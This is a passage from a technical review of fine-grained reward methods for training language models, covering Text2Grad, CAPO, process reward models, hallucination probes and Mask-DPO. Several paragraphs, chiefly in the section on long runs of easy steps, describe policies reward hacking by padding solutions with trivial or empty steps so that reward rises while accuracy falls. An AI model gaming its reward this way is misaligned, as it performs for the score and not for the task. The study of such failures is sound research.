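Here $V_t$ is the value model's prediction before token $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the surprise at that token, meaning its reward plus the change in the prediction. Each token gets its own surprise plus those of all later tokens, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per token. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards worth less. The setting $\lambda$ controls how far the estimate relies on the actual later rewards rather than the value model's predictions.

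With $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$ and no value model, the false date in the Berlin Wall sentence would still end up positive, at about +1.45 instead of +2.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that was supposed to test two strings joined in either order but didn't. The reward model marked a loop over the first string and identified the missing checks. According to the paper, a single update then rewrote only the marked lines. The marks cannot have supplied the new lines, so the policy must already have given them some probability.

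### What the accuracy figures measure

Wang and colleagues checked the reward model against GPT-4o's labels on individual tokens, and they also had human annotators rate its output.

| Dataset | Good tokens: precision / recall | Poor tokens: precision / recall | Human-rated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.43 | 86% |
| UltraFeedback | 0.66 / 0.43 | 0.46 / 0.22 | 82% |
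| Code | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 94% |

Precision and recall here measure how closely the 8-billion-parameter reward model's labels match GPT-4o's. Of every 100 tokens that GPT-4o marked as poor in UltraFeedback answers, the reward model marked 22, plus about 26 others that GPT-4o had not. For code, it marked 71 of every 100, plus about 14 others. Errors in programs are easier to locate, and GPT-4o had the test results when labeling the code.

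A precision of 0.46 is still well above chance. Between 63% and 70% of all tokens were neutral, and GPT-4o marked somewhat fewer poor passages than good ones in UltraFeedback. If the two kinds were similar in length, marking tokens as poor at random would have been right about one time in seven. Some of the disagreement is only about where passages start and end. Of the 528 passages that the reward model marked as poor in the UltraFeedback test, 167 exactly matched one of GPT-4o's, and the paper reports 274 partial overlaps.

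The human ratings don't measure how many errors the reward model missed. Three annotators looked at 100 examples from each dataset and judged whether the critique was accurate and whether the marked spans were correct and followed from it. They saw an explanation with each mark and did not mark the responses themselves first. A reward model that quoted one obvious error and missed nine others could therefore get a perfect score. This is how UltraFeedback can have a human-rated accuracy of 82% and a recall of 0.22 on poor tokens.

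The gap also has an explanation more favourable to the reward model. GPT-4o was told to pick only the most important phrases, so a passage it skipped may still be poor. If the reward model marks such a passage, human annotators could accept the mark even though it counts as an error against GPT-4o's labels. The low precision therefore overstates the reward model's errors by an unknown amount, but the human ratings don't cover anything the reward model missed.

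Wang and colleagues defend the low recall by arguing that precision matters more, because a reward with the wrong sign corrupts the update, while a missed token only makes the feedback sparser. The argument is sound, but it fits code much better than UltraFeedback, where GPT-4o gave a different label to more than half of the tokens the critic marked as poor. The paper doesn't report how many of those tokens GPT-4o labeled good, which would give the reward the wrong sign, and how many it left neutral.

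### Results against ordinary PPO

The policies were 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3.1 models. The code figure is the average share of problems solved on HumanEval, MBPP and stricter versions of both. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figure is the policy's win rate against a reference model, as judged by a GPT-4 model.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | Text2Grad without prior reasoning | Text2Grad |
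|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.195 | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Code, average % solved | 61.1 | 62.5 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, % | 22.6 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
| MT-Bench, 1 to 10 | 6.87 | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.58 |

The code result deserves the most weight because it is scored by unit tests rather than a language model, but the gain over PPO varied by benchmark. On the stricter version of MBPP, Text2Grad solved 61.6% of problems and PPO solved 55.8%. On the stricter version of HumanEval, the figures were 61.6% and 61.0%, a difference of one program out of 164. The summary result rests mainly on ROUGE-L, which moved in the opposite direction from human judgement in the RELC experiments, though GPT-4 also rated Text2Grad's summaries above PPO's.

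Some of the gains in the paper's text are larger than those in its tables. The text gives the improvement over PPO on summaries as 6.7 ROUGE-L points, but in the table it is 2.9, and the 6.7-point margin is over DPO. The tables also don't show how much results varied between runs, but a repetition with Mistral 7B as the policy makes luck a less likely explanation for the gains. In that repetition, Text2Grad's code average was 45.3, compared with 42.4 for PPO, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 29.4%, compared with 19.6%.

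It is less clear that the token labels caused the gains. PPO's reward models learned from the datasets' preference pairs or, for code, from pairs based on test results, while Text2Grad's learned from GPT-4o's critiques. The methods therefore differed in both the source of their feedback and how fine-grained it was. Yoon and colleagues separated these factors in the TLCR experiments by also training on GPT-4's edits with a response-level reward, but Wang and colleagues did not test a version that turned GPT-4o's verdict into a single score.

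Text2Grad also reached a ROUGE-L of 0.286 when the marks came from human feedback on the summaries. That is nearly as high as with GPT-4o's marks and well above PPO's 0.262, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on GPT-4o. Another experiment had GPT-4o label every clause of a summary or block of a program as correct or incorrect, and trained a process reward model on those labels. PPO with that model did worse than ordinary PPO, scoring 0.254 on summaries and 60.3 on code, so finer feedback from a strong annotator was evidently not enough to improve on PPO. Unlike Text2Grad's annotator, which could choose what to mark, the process reward model had to score everything.

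### Reasoning first and marking less

In one version, GPT-4o marked passages without first writing an explanation. Training on these weaker labels harmed the model's coding, and it solved 59.2% of problems, fewer than before any reinforcement learning and fewer than with PPO. Skipping the explanation also lowered the AlpacaEval score by 6.1 points, but it lowered ROUGE-L on summaries by only 0.016, and the policy still beat PPO there.

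The reward model marked code more cautiously when it reasoned first. The precision of its marks for poor passages rose from 0.75 to 0.84, while recall fell from 0.78 to 0.71. GPT-4o, which was told to penalise broad selections such as whole functions, preferred the marks made after reasoning 72% of the time and those made without it 21% of the time. Broad marks probably do the most harm in code, because penalising a correct line can remove something the program needs, whereas a summary can lose a phrase and still be usable.

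Still, a nine-point rise in precision may not fully explain a 6.9-point difference in problems solved. GPT-4o's marks were probably worse without reasoning, and measuring agreement with GPT-4o may not reveal that. The experiment also removed the reasoning and the written critique together, so the benefit could come from either, though Wang and colleagues conclude that natural-language explanations are essential.

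Marking more of the text was worse still. Text2Grad gives a nonzero reward to about 30% of the tokens in a summary. When Wang and colleagues tried labelling token by token, about 70% were marked, and ROUGE-L dropped from 0.291 to 0.196, almost exactly the policy's score before reinforcement learning. Three other measures of overlap with the reference fell below their scores from before that training. Most of the marks landed on verbs and function words, which are rarely good or bad in themselves. These marks add noise, which GAE passes back to earlier words. The dense labels also took more output tokens to produce, 273 per UltraFeedback answer compared with 40 for quotations.

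Dense labels can work in some settings. Ouyang and colleagues scored every word and improved on PPO, but they were working with search queries, which are short and made up almost entirely of words that carry meaning. Most words in a summary are there because the grammar needs them.

Adjusting the rewards inside each quoted passage didn't help either. Giving nouns and verbs the full reward and other words a fifth of it lowered ROUGE-L to 0.237, and concentrating the reward on the start of each passage lowered it to 0.253. Both scores are below ordinary PPO. If marking function words did harm, reducing their share of the reward should have helped. Picking the right passage seems to matter more, and once the annotator has done that, giving the whole passage the same reward works best.

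### Are token rewards three times as effective for early tokens?

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for their results, that token rewards are "nearly 3× more effective for early credit assignment". The figure comes from the weights in GAE. Suppose one response is better than another because of a phrase 20 tokens before the end. With a response-level reward, the credit arrives at the last token and has to travel back 20 places, shrinking by 5% at each, so $0.95^{20}$ or about 36% of it reaches the phrase. With a token reward, the phrase gets its credit immediately and in full. The ratio is

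$$\frac{1}{0.95^{20}} \approx 2.8$$

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends entirely on setting $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$. If $\gamma\lambda = 1$, the signal doesn't shrink as it travels back, and the ratio is 1 at any distance. At 0.95, the ratio grows with distance. For the first token of an average UltraFeedback answer, which has 276 tokens, the same formula makes token rewards more than a million times as effective, and no training result shows a gain close to that large.

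Lambert and *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) both describe a discount factor of 1 as common practice for language models, and RELC used it too. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that this avoids penalising long responses relative to short ones. Lambert also gives 0.95 as a common default for $\lambda$, so a combined factor of 0.95 is realistic, but it has a different meaning when it comes from $\lambda$ alone.

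With $\gamma = 1$, a low $\lambda$ makes the estimate depend more on the value model and less on the final reward. An accurate value model lowers its prediction as soon as the policy writes "1987". That drop is the surprise at the date itself, and it has full weight. Later surprises average out to zero, so shrinking them makes no difference on average. *TPPO* (2026), a paper on tracking-value PPO for reasoning models, analyzes the two extremes of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, the signal for a token before the last is the change in the value model's prediction. At $\lambda = 1$, the setting in its main experiments, the estimate equals, on average, the true change in value. Wang and colleagues' derivation holds the value predictions fixed, which removes the part of PPO that carries credit back to early tokens.

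The fading is a problem when the value model is poor. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) shows that the final reward shrinks to almost nothing before it reaches the early tokens of a long chain of reasoning. Its remedy is to set $\lambda$ to 1 when training the value model. A developer can therefore remove the factor of 2.8 by changing a setting, without any token labels.

Without discounting, rewarding each token separately still has some benefit, but it goes to late tokens. In the sentence about the Berlin Wall, correct labels give six words +1 and the date −1, for a total of 5. A single reward at the end credits every token with the full 5. With token-level rewards, "The" at the start still gets 5, since all the rewards come after it, but "decades" at the end gets only its own +1. The other 4 points come from earlier words, which "decades" could not have influenced. OpenAI's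 *Extra Material*, part of a course on reinforcement learning, proves that an action should get no credit for rewards that came before it. On average those rewards cancel out of the update, but in any one batch they add noise.

A perfect value model would subtract the 4 points by itself, but it would have to learn from many final scores how much each word contributed. Token rewards provide that information directly, so their remaining advantage is faster learning from the same number of responses. The training curves are consistent with this, since Text2Grad converged 22% faster than PPO on summaries and RELC also needed fewer samples. The 59.2% on code shows that this advantage quickly disappears when the marks are poor.

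## CAPO: marking the wrong steps in mathematical reasoning

Mathematics is easier to label than summaries or dialogue. Software can check the final answer, a written solution already divides into steps, and most steps are plainly right or wrong. But an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, reinforces any wrong steps in a solution that ends correctly. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts read model-written solutions that ended in the correct answer. They found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions to school problems and 51.8% of the solutions to olympiad-level problems from a set called Omni-MATH.

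*CAPO* (Credit Assignment Policy Optimization), by Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), keeps the outcome reward and uses a large general-purpose model to mark the wrong steps. Tokens in those steps then receive less reward.

### Process reward models before CAPO

Lightman and colleagues popularized process reward models, which score every step of a solution, in their 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They hired people to label the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems, then trained a model on the labels. Such models did better at picking the best of many finished solutions than models that scored only the whole solution.

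Human labels of this kind are expensive, so later developers mostly estimated them by sampling several continuations from each step, as VinePPO does, and calling the step correct if some reached the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a model can recover from a bad step or reach the right answer by luck, and can also fail after a good step. The estimate therefore measures the chance of success from that point on, which is what a value model predicts, and not whether the step is correct. CAPO instead asks the annotator directly whether the step is correct.

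### One pass, several critiques

Software splits the policy's solution at blank lines and numbers the pieces. An annotator model with 70 or 72 billion parameters then reads the whole solution in one pass, alongside a reference solution. It labels the policy's solution correct or incorrect and, if incorrect, lists the numbers of the wrong steps. The prompt includes the instruction that a step isn't wrong merely because it uses an earlier wrong result. A critique should therefore mark "12 × 3 = 35" but not a later step with "35 + 10 = 45", whereas an edit would change both.

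The prompt can miss wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. One training problem asks in how many ways two players with twenty-sided dice can each roll a factor of the other's number. They must roll the same number, so there are 20 ways. In one solution, the policy wrongly ruled out the number 1, listed the 19 others and still concluded that there were 20. The annotator can mark that reasoning only if it first declares the solution incorrect, even though the answer matches the reference. Xie and colleagues don't report how often it does this.

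A single critique is noisy, so the annotator writes four, and software combines them. Majority voting marks a step as wrong if at least half of the critiques list it, while intersection voting requires all four to list it. Suppose each critique lists a wrong step 60% of the time and a correct step 10% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Wrong steps marked | Correct steps marked |
|---|---|---|
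| One critique | 60% | 10% |
| Majority of four (two or more) | 82% | 5% |
| Intersection of four | 13% | 0.01% |

Majority voting improves both precision and recall here, while intersection reaches near-perfect precision but loses most of the recall. In practice, all four critiques come from the same model and will often contain the same mistake, which voting can't remove, so the gain over one critique is smaller than in the table.

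### Combining the answer with the steps

Each token in a solution gets the reward

$$R_t = W_{\text{whole}}\, r - W_{\text{process}}\, e_t$$

where $r$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and $e_t$ is 1 if the token lies in a step marked as wrong. The main experiments set $W_{\text{whole}}$ to 2 and $W_{\text{process}}$ to 1. The table compares this with two heavier step penalties.

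| Token | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, correct step | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Right answer, wrong step | +1 | 0 | −3 |
| Wrong answer, correct step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, wrong step | −1 | −2 | −5 |

With a penalty of 1, every token in a successful solution gets a higher reward than any token in a failed one, and within each solution, tokens in steps labeled wrong get less than the others. With equal weights, a bad step in a successful solution gets 0, the same as a good step in a failed one, so the policy is no longer trained to prefer either. With a penalty of 5, a wrong step in a successful solution gets a lower reward than a correct-looking step in a failed one.

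The ambiguity with equal weights is narrower than Xie and colleagues suggest. They describe the four cases as if each applied to a whole response, but the formula scores each token separately. If one step in ten of a successful solution is wrong, the other nine still earn +2. Their experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B fits this reading. Its scores on the three mathematics tests average 30.2 with a penalty of 1, 29.5 with 2 (equal weights), 29.3 with 0.1 and 26.2 with 5. (The paper prints lower averages, which don't follow from the scores it lists.) Only the penalty of 5 clearly hurt performance, and equal weights gave the best result on one of the tests, MATH500.

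CAPO then turns rewards into advantages as GRPO does, except that it takes the average and standard deviation over all the tokens in the group of solutions. Each token gets only its own reward, with no share of later ones, so later good steps can't give a wrong step a positive total the way they did for the wrong date in the Berlin Wall example.

The subtraction matters more than it seems to. For example, four solutions might each have four steps of equal length. One solution has no wrong steps, and the other three each fail because of one wrong step.

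| Token | GRPO | CAPO, penalty 1 | CAPO, penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the successful solution | +1.73 | +1.62 | +1.04 |
| Correct step in a failed solution | −0.58 | −0.30 | +0.19 |
| Wrong step in a failed solution | −0.58 | −1.26 | −1.95 |

Xie and colleagues say that CAPO keeps the correct parts of a failed solution from being unfairly penalised. With their weights, CAPO only halves the penalty in this example, because a reward of 0 is still below the group's average.

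CAPO differs most from GRPO when all the solutions in a group fail or all succeed. GRPO then gives every token an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. If all four solutions fail with one wrong step each, CAPO gives the correct steps an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. The size of the penalty doesn't change these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. That may be why even a penalty of 0.1 had some effect. It also fits the paper's observation that step labels help most late in training, when many solutions to a problem have the same outcome.

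### Results on four policies

Xie and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 policies with Qwen2.5-72B as the annotator, and two Llama 3 policies with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the annotator. The table shows the policies' average scores on mathematics tests. The second column shows scores from training that added the annotator's verdict on the whole response to the outcome reward.

| Policy | GRPO | GRPO with a whole-response verdict | CAPO, one critique | CAPO, intersection | CAPO, majority |
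|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 31.1 | 34.4 | 33.7 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3 3B | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.8 | 28.9 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 13.4 | 13.7 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 13.9 |

The second column provides a comparison that the Text2Grad experiments lacked. It uses the same annotator without step labels, and the result is almost no better than GRPO alone. This suggests that the gain comes from locating the errors, not just from using a stronger model. A control with randomly marked steps, like the one Cao and colleagues ran for RELC, would have strengthened the evidence.

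The largest gain, 3.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, is weaker evidence than it looks. Half of it comes from AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where the score rose from 3.6% to 10.8%, or from about one problem to three. The baseline is also weak, because GRPO did not improve on the model's average of 31.3 after supervised fine-tuning. One possible reason is the learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-8}$, which is 150 times smaller than the one in the first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), though the two set-ups differ in many other ways. Xie and colleagues say they trained every model until it stopped improving.

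Across seven tests, the paper reports that Qwen2.5-7B averaged 37.0 with CAPO's majority voting and 34.5 with GRPO. However, the scores it lists average 37.4 and 35.4. All of the improvement is in mathematics, since the three science and general knowledge tests averaged 40.8 with CAPO and 41.0 with GRPO.

Voting improved scores less than the step labels did. For Qwen2.5-7B, using a single critique gave 34.4, and marking every step that any of the four critiques listed gave 35.0, slightly more than majority voting. The two smallest policies did best when only steps listed by all four critiques were marked. Xie and colleagues suggest that weak models need precise labels while stronger ones benefit from more room to explore. With four policies and differences this small, the pattern could also be chance.

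They also varied the number of critiques for Qwen2.5-1.5B with intersection voting. The average on the general tests rose from 33.2 with two critiques to 34.1 with four and 35.0 with eight, and the mathematics scores rose too. Because intersection gets stricter with every critique, these gains suggest that precision mattered more than recall for this policy. However, the extra critiques take a lot of compute. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, so four critiques of each solution require 64 passes through a 72-billion-parameter model, and eight require 128.

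Removing the reference solution lowered Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics average only slightly, from 33.1 to 32.4. Yang and colleagues found a much larger benefit from references, but they tested a small model correcting its own failures. CAPO's far larger annotator can probably check most of the training problems without a reference.

### Long runs of easy steps

With the penalty set to 5, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to write long solutions full of simple, correct steps. The average reward per token rose during training while accuracy on final answers fell, and the model ended up worse at mathematics than before reinforcement learning.

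Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already reported a cruder version of this problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a policy with PPO, adding a process reward model's scores to the outcome reward. Almost every harmless step scored above zero, so the policy filled its solutions with steps that did nothing, and eventually with single words and emoji. It solved fewer problems than a policy trained on the outcome reward alone.

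Two remedies each made training stable when tested. One subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so good steps get a reward of zero and bad steps get a negative one. The other uses the difference between neighbouring steps' scores as the reward, so most terms cancel when the rewards are added up, and extra steps can't raise the total indefinitely.

CAPO's formula already resembles the first remedy, because a correct step never earns a bonus. The exploit can still work because CAPO subtracts the group's average. In the example with one success and three failures, a penalty of 5 pulls the average below zero, and the correct steps of failed solutions go from −0.30 to +0.19. Training then reinforces those steps even though the solutions failed, which favors easy steps because they are the most likely to be correct. Padding also lowers the average penalty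 per token, from 1.25 when one step in four is wrong to 0.25 when one in twenty is.

This is hard to spot from the reward. With the recommended weights, CAPO's responses also grew longer and earned more reward per token. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign of useful exploration, but that interpretation is justified only because accuracy rose too. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites studies that found the opposite exploit, in which policies wrote extremely few steps.

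### How well models find the first wrong step

Xie and colleagues did not measure how accurate their annotators were, but *ProcessBench* tested the one they used for the Qwen policies. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions, and for each one a model must find the first wrong step or say that there is none. It ignores later steps because it's debatable whether a step that builds on an error can be correct. At least three experts with doctoral-level training had to agree on each label. *ProcessBench* discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of five experts agreed, so the remaining cases are the clearer ones.

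The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the exact first error and the share of error-free solutions it leaves unmarked. The table combines results from Zheng and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues, who all worked in Alibaba's Qwen team.

| Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 7B process reward model, labels estimated from continuations | 40.1 |
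| 7B process reward model, labels from Qwen2.5-72B | 46.5 |
| 7B process reward model, human labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 87.9 |

On competition problems from the MATH dataset, which two of the CAPO policies trained on, Qwen2.5-72B found the first error in 46% of flawed solutions and marked no errors in 93% of flawless ones. These figures come from a vote over eight answers, without a reference solution, so CAPO's annotator may do somewhat better or worse. The Llama annotator's accuracy is uncertain because 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 score from 29.1 to 58.0, and the CAPO paper doesn't make clear which one was used.

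The second row of the table supports CAPO's choice to use the annotator directly. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Qwen2.5-72B's step labels scored well below Qwen2.5-72B itself, so CAPO avoids a loss that can come with training a smaller model on the labels, as TLCR and Text2Grad do. But careful training can more than make up for that loss. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the annotator and the continuations agreed on where the error was. This removed about 60% of the data, yet a model trained on the rest was about as good as one trained on all the annotator's labels. They applied the same filter to a larger dataset to train their final models, and even the smaller one beat the 72-billion-parameter annotator by 12 points.

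Qwen released that model seven months before CAPO appeared, yet CAPO's experiments include no trained process reward model. Xie and colleagues object that such models need a separate call for each step. But Qwen's models output a score at the end of each step, so they can score a finished solution in a single pass.

The usual test of process reward models had hidden these differences because it checks only the final answer, so a model isn't penalized for overlooking bad steps in a solution that ends correctly. In this test, the models had to pick the best of eight solutions. The one trained on estimated labels did best, with 65.9% correct, and the one trained on human labels did worst, with 64.9%. Taking the most common answer gave 66.2%.

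These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and o1-mini's lead suggests that annotators that reason at length are much better at this task. CAPO's prompt, by contrast, ends by asking for the answer directly. Specialised training on step labels still helps small models. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the best overall *ProcessBench* score of the models compared, and a model trained on inferred labels did very badly.

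### DeepSeek's objections, and step labels in 2026

*DeepSeek-R1* showed that outcome rewards alone could produce strong reasoning, and its section on failed attempts gives three reasons for leaving out process reward models. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. It published no figures for this comparison and said its failures didn't rule the approach out.

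CAPO answers the second objection best. Its annotator needs no human step labels, and its marks helped even though they were imperfect. The third objection still applies, but less strongly, because the exploit appeared only when the step penalty outweighed the outcome.

The first remains open. The solutions in *ProcessBench* average between five and nine steps, and CAPO's policies produce solutions in a similar style. DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per contest problem, much of it to try ideas, check them and backtrack. Testing and abandoning a wrong idea is part of solving the problem, so penalizing that step would discourage the search. Step labels for such reasoning would have to distinguish errors that the solution relies on from errors that it corrects, and CAPO's prompt doesn't include this distinction.

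*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) still argues for looking beyond the final answer. It conjectures that outcome rewards teach models to guess an answer and verify it instead of deriving it, because both earn the reward, and recommends penalising the process in training. It presents no training experiment to test this. On the other side, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reward hacking is structural, since reward models receive only the text of a solution and can't verify the reasoning behind it.

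Many newer methods therefore tie the step reward to something measurable. Posterior-GRPO, a method for code, makes its reward for reasoning depend on the result of running the program. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, go further with a system called TraceLift. The policy writes only the reasoning, and a second model, which never changes, uses it to produce the answer. The second model also attempts the problem without the reasoning, and the difference between its two success rates is the uplift. The reward is

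$$R = 0.5\,(\text{success}) + 0.5\,(\text{quality} \times \text{uplift})$$

where a reward model trained on AI ratings supplies the quality score. Long runs of easy steps earn nothing from the second term unless they help the other model succeed. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy in mathematics was 69.2%, compared with 64.7% when only success counted. With the stronger Qwen3-4B the gain was just 0.8 points.

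TraceLift avoids the exploit by giving one reward to the whole chain of reasoning, but that reward doesn't identify where the error is. Research on finer credit has moved toward agents. Of the 56 core methods in Zhang's survey of credit assignment, which runs to July 2026, 21 deal with reasoning and 31 with agents or a mixture of the two. The natural unit of credit for an agent is a turn or a tool call, which has a clear boundary but seldom has a reference solution to check it against.

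## Labelling false statements with a model that can search the web

CAPO's annotator had a reference solution for every problem, but a question about a person's life or a court case usually has none. An annotator that relies on its memory may make the same factual errors as the policy. One that can search the web can check the facts against outside sources, though its labels then depend on what the search returns.

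### From search results to token labels

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a model with web search to find hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that a model presents as fact. They collected more than 20,000 prompts on subjects from viral DNA to landmark court cases, and told the models answering them to include as many names, dates and numbers as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer (people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations), searched for evidence on each one, and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. An entity also had to be right in its context, so a real scientist credited with someone else's discovery should not be labelled "Supported".

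Earlier fact-checking systems rewrote an answer as a list of separate claims, which no longer lined up with the original tokens. Claude instead copied each entity word for word from the answer. Software then matched each entity to the answer's tokens, as in Text2Grad, and discarded any it couldn't match. This removes cases where the annotator hallucinates, such as when it disputes the size of an investment that the answer never mentioned.

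The median span was five tokens long. Many of the longer spans covered false claims about how real things are related. For example, an answer that gives the wrong reason why the US Senate never ratified a treaty may contain no invented name or date to mark. In such cases, Claude marked the whole phrase.

### How accurate the labels are

A human annotator checked 50 of the entities by searching the web, without seeing Claude's labels, and reached the same label as Claude for 84% of them. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. The check did not cover errors that Claude never marked.

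To measure how many false statements Claude misses, Obeso and colleagues had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages and plant 904 factual errors in them. Claude caught 729, or 80.6%. It correctly labelled every planted error that it picked out for checking, and missed the other 175 because it never picked them out.

Claude also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it picked out in the unchanged text. Because most entities are true, even this rate produces many wrong marks. If 20 entities in 100 are false, these rates give about 16 correct marks and 13 wrong ones, a precision of 56%. Claude probably makes some of these errors because it is prompted to be sceptical of obscure claims and to choose "Insufficient Information" when it can't confirm one. Wikipedia material is likely to be easier to check than the errors models make on their own.

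### Detectors that read the model's activations

Searching for every entity is too slow to do while a model writes. Obeso and colleagues therefore trained probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activations, to predict Claude's labels. The simplest probe gives token $i$ the score

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i+b)}}$$

where $h_i$ is the list of activations at that token in a layer near the end of the model, and training sets only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. It costs almost nothing to run, because the model computes the activations anyway. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's own weights.

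Every token in a false span is labelled false, even though the error may be in only a few of them, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". The loss therefore has a second part that uses only the highest token score in each span. This part trains the probe to give a high score to at least one token in a false span and low scores to all tokens in a supported span. Training starts with the token-by-token loss and gradually shifts to the second part, which lets the probe give high scores to just the wrong digits.

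The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen false entity scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is chance. The first three methods measure the model's uncertainty. Perplexity is high when the model gave its chosen token a low probability, and entropy is high when it spread its probability over many tokens. Semantic entropy samples ten continuations and measures how much their meanings differ.

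| Method | Long answers, AUC | Long answers, share of false entities found at 10% false alarms | Medical answers, AUC | Trivia, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes' advantage is clearest in long answers. On trivia with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, plain entropy (0.94) beat the linear probe (0.92). Asking the models directly whether a sentence they had written contained a hallucination worked badly on long answers, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.68, even though the probes could detect hallucinations from the models' activations.

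For long answers, the test labels also came from Claude, so a probe could score well by learning Claude's tendencies, such as labelling obscure details false. The trivia results are evidence against this, because their labels come from comparison with known answers. On trivia, linear probes for the 8B model trained only on Claude's labels for long answers came within 0.05 AUC of probes trained on trivia. Claude's labels must therefore contain a good deal of information about which statements are true, despite the false alarms.

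### Keeping true and false sentences apart in DPO

Because DPO compares whole answers, it encourages any false sentences in the preferred answer and discourages any true sentences in the rejected one. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses sentence labels to leave both kinds out of the loss. The labels come from ANAH-v2, a model trained to mark hallucinated sentences, but the masking would also work with labels from a model that searches the web.

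The policy writes several answers to a question, and ANAH-v2 labels every sentence. The answer with the largest share of true sentences becomes the preferred one and the answer with the smallest share the rejected one. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{i \in T_w} \ell_i \;-\; \beta \sum_{j \in F_l} \ell_j\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the logarithm of the ratio of a sentence's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. $T_w$ contains only the true sentences of the preferred answer, and $F_l$ contains only the false sentences of the rejected one. Ordinary DPO sums over all sentences in both answers.

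Suppose the policy writes "The Berlin Wall went up in 1961. It fell in 1987. Germany reunified in 1990." Two of these three sentences are true, so the response could be preferred or rejected, depending on how good the other responses are. The table shows which way training pushes each sentence's probability.

| Sentence | Preferred, DPO | Preferred, masked | Rejected, DPO | Rejected, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
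| The Berlin Wall went up in 1961. | up | up | down | none |
| It fell in 1987. | up | none | down | down |
| Germany reunified in 1990. | up | up | down | none |

When the answer is preferred, masking the false sentence stops training from encouraging the false date but doesn't discourage it. Training discourages the date only when the sentence appears in a rejected answer, and then it penalizes "It fell in" along with "1987". The masked sentence also stays in the context, so the policy learns to write the third sentence after a false one.

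Masking has an advantage over using labels as rewards. With masking, a wrong label can leave a harmful push in place or remove a useful one, but it can't reverse a push the way the misplaced labels did in the twelve-token example. Labelling errors can still reverse a push if they cause the wrong answer to be preferred.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 others. ANAH-v2 labelled 49.2% of the original model's sentences true, 68.4% after ordinary DPO on the same kind of pairs and 77.5% with masking. Because ANAH-v2 had also supplied the training labels, Gu and colleagues repeated the test with FActScore, a separate method that checks individual facts, and got 19.4%, 23.4% and 25.6%. These gains are much smaller, but on both measures about a third of the improvement came from masking and the rest from choosing better pairs, which needs only a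 score for each answer.

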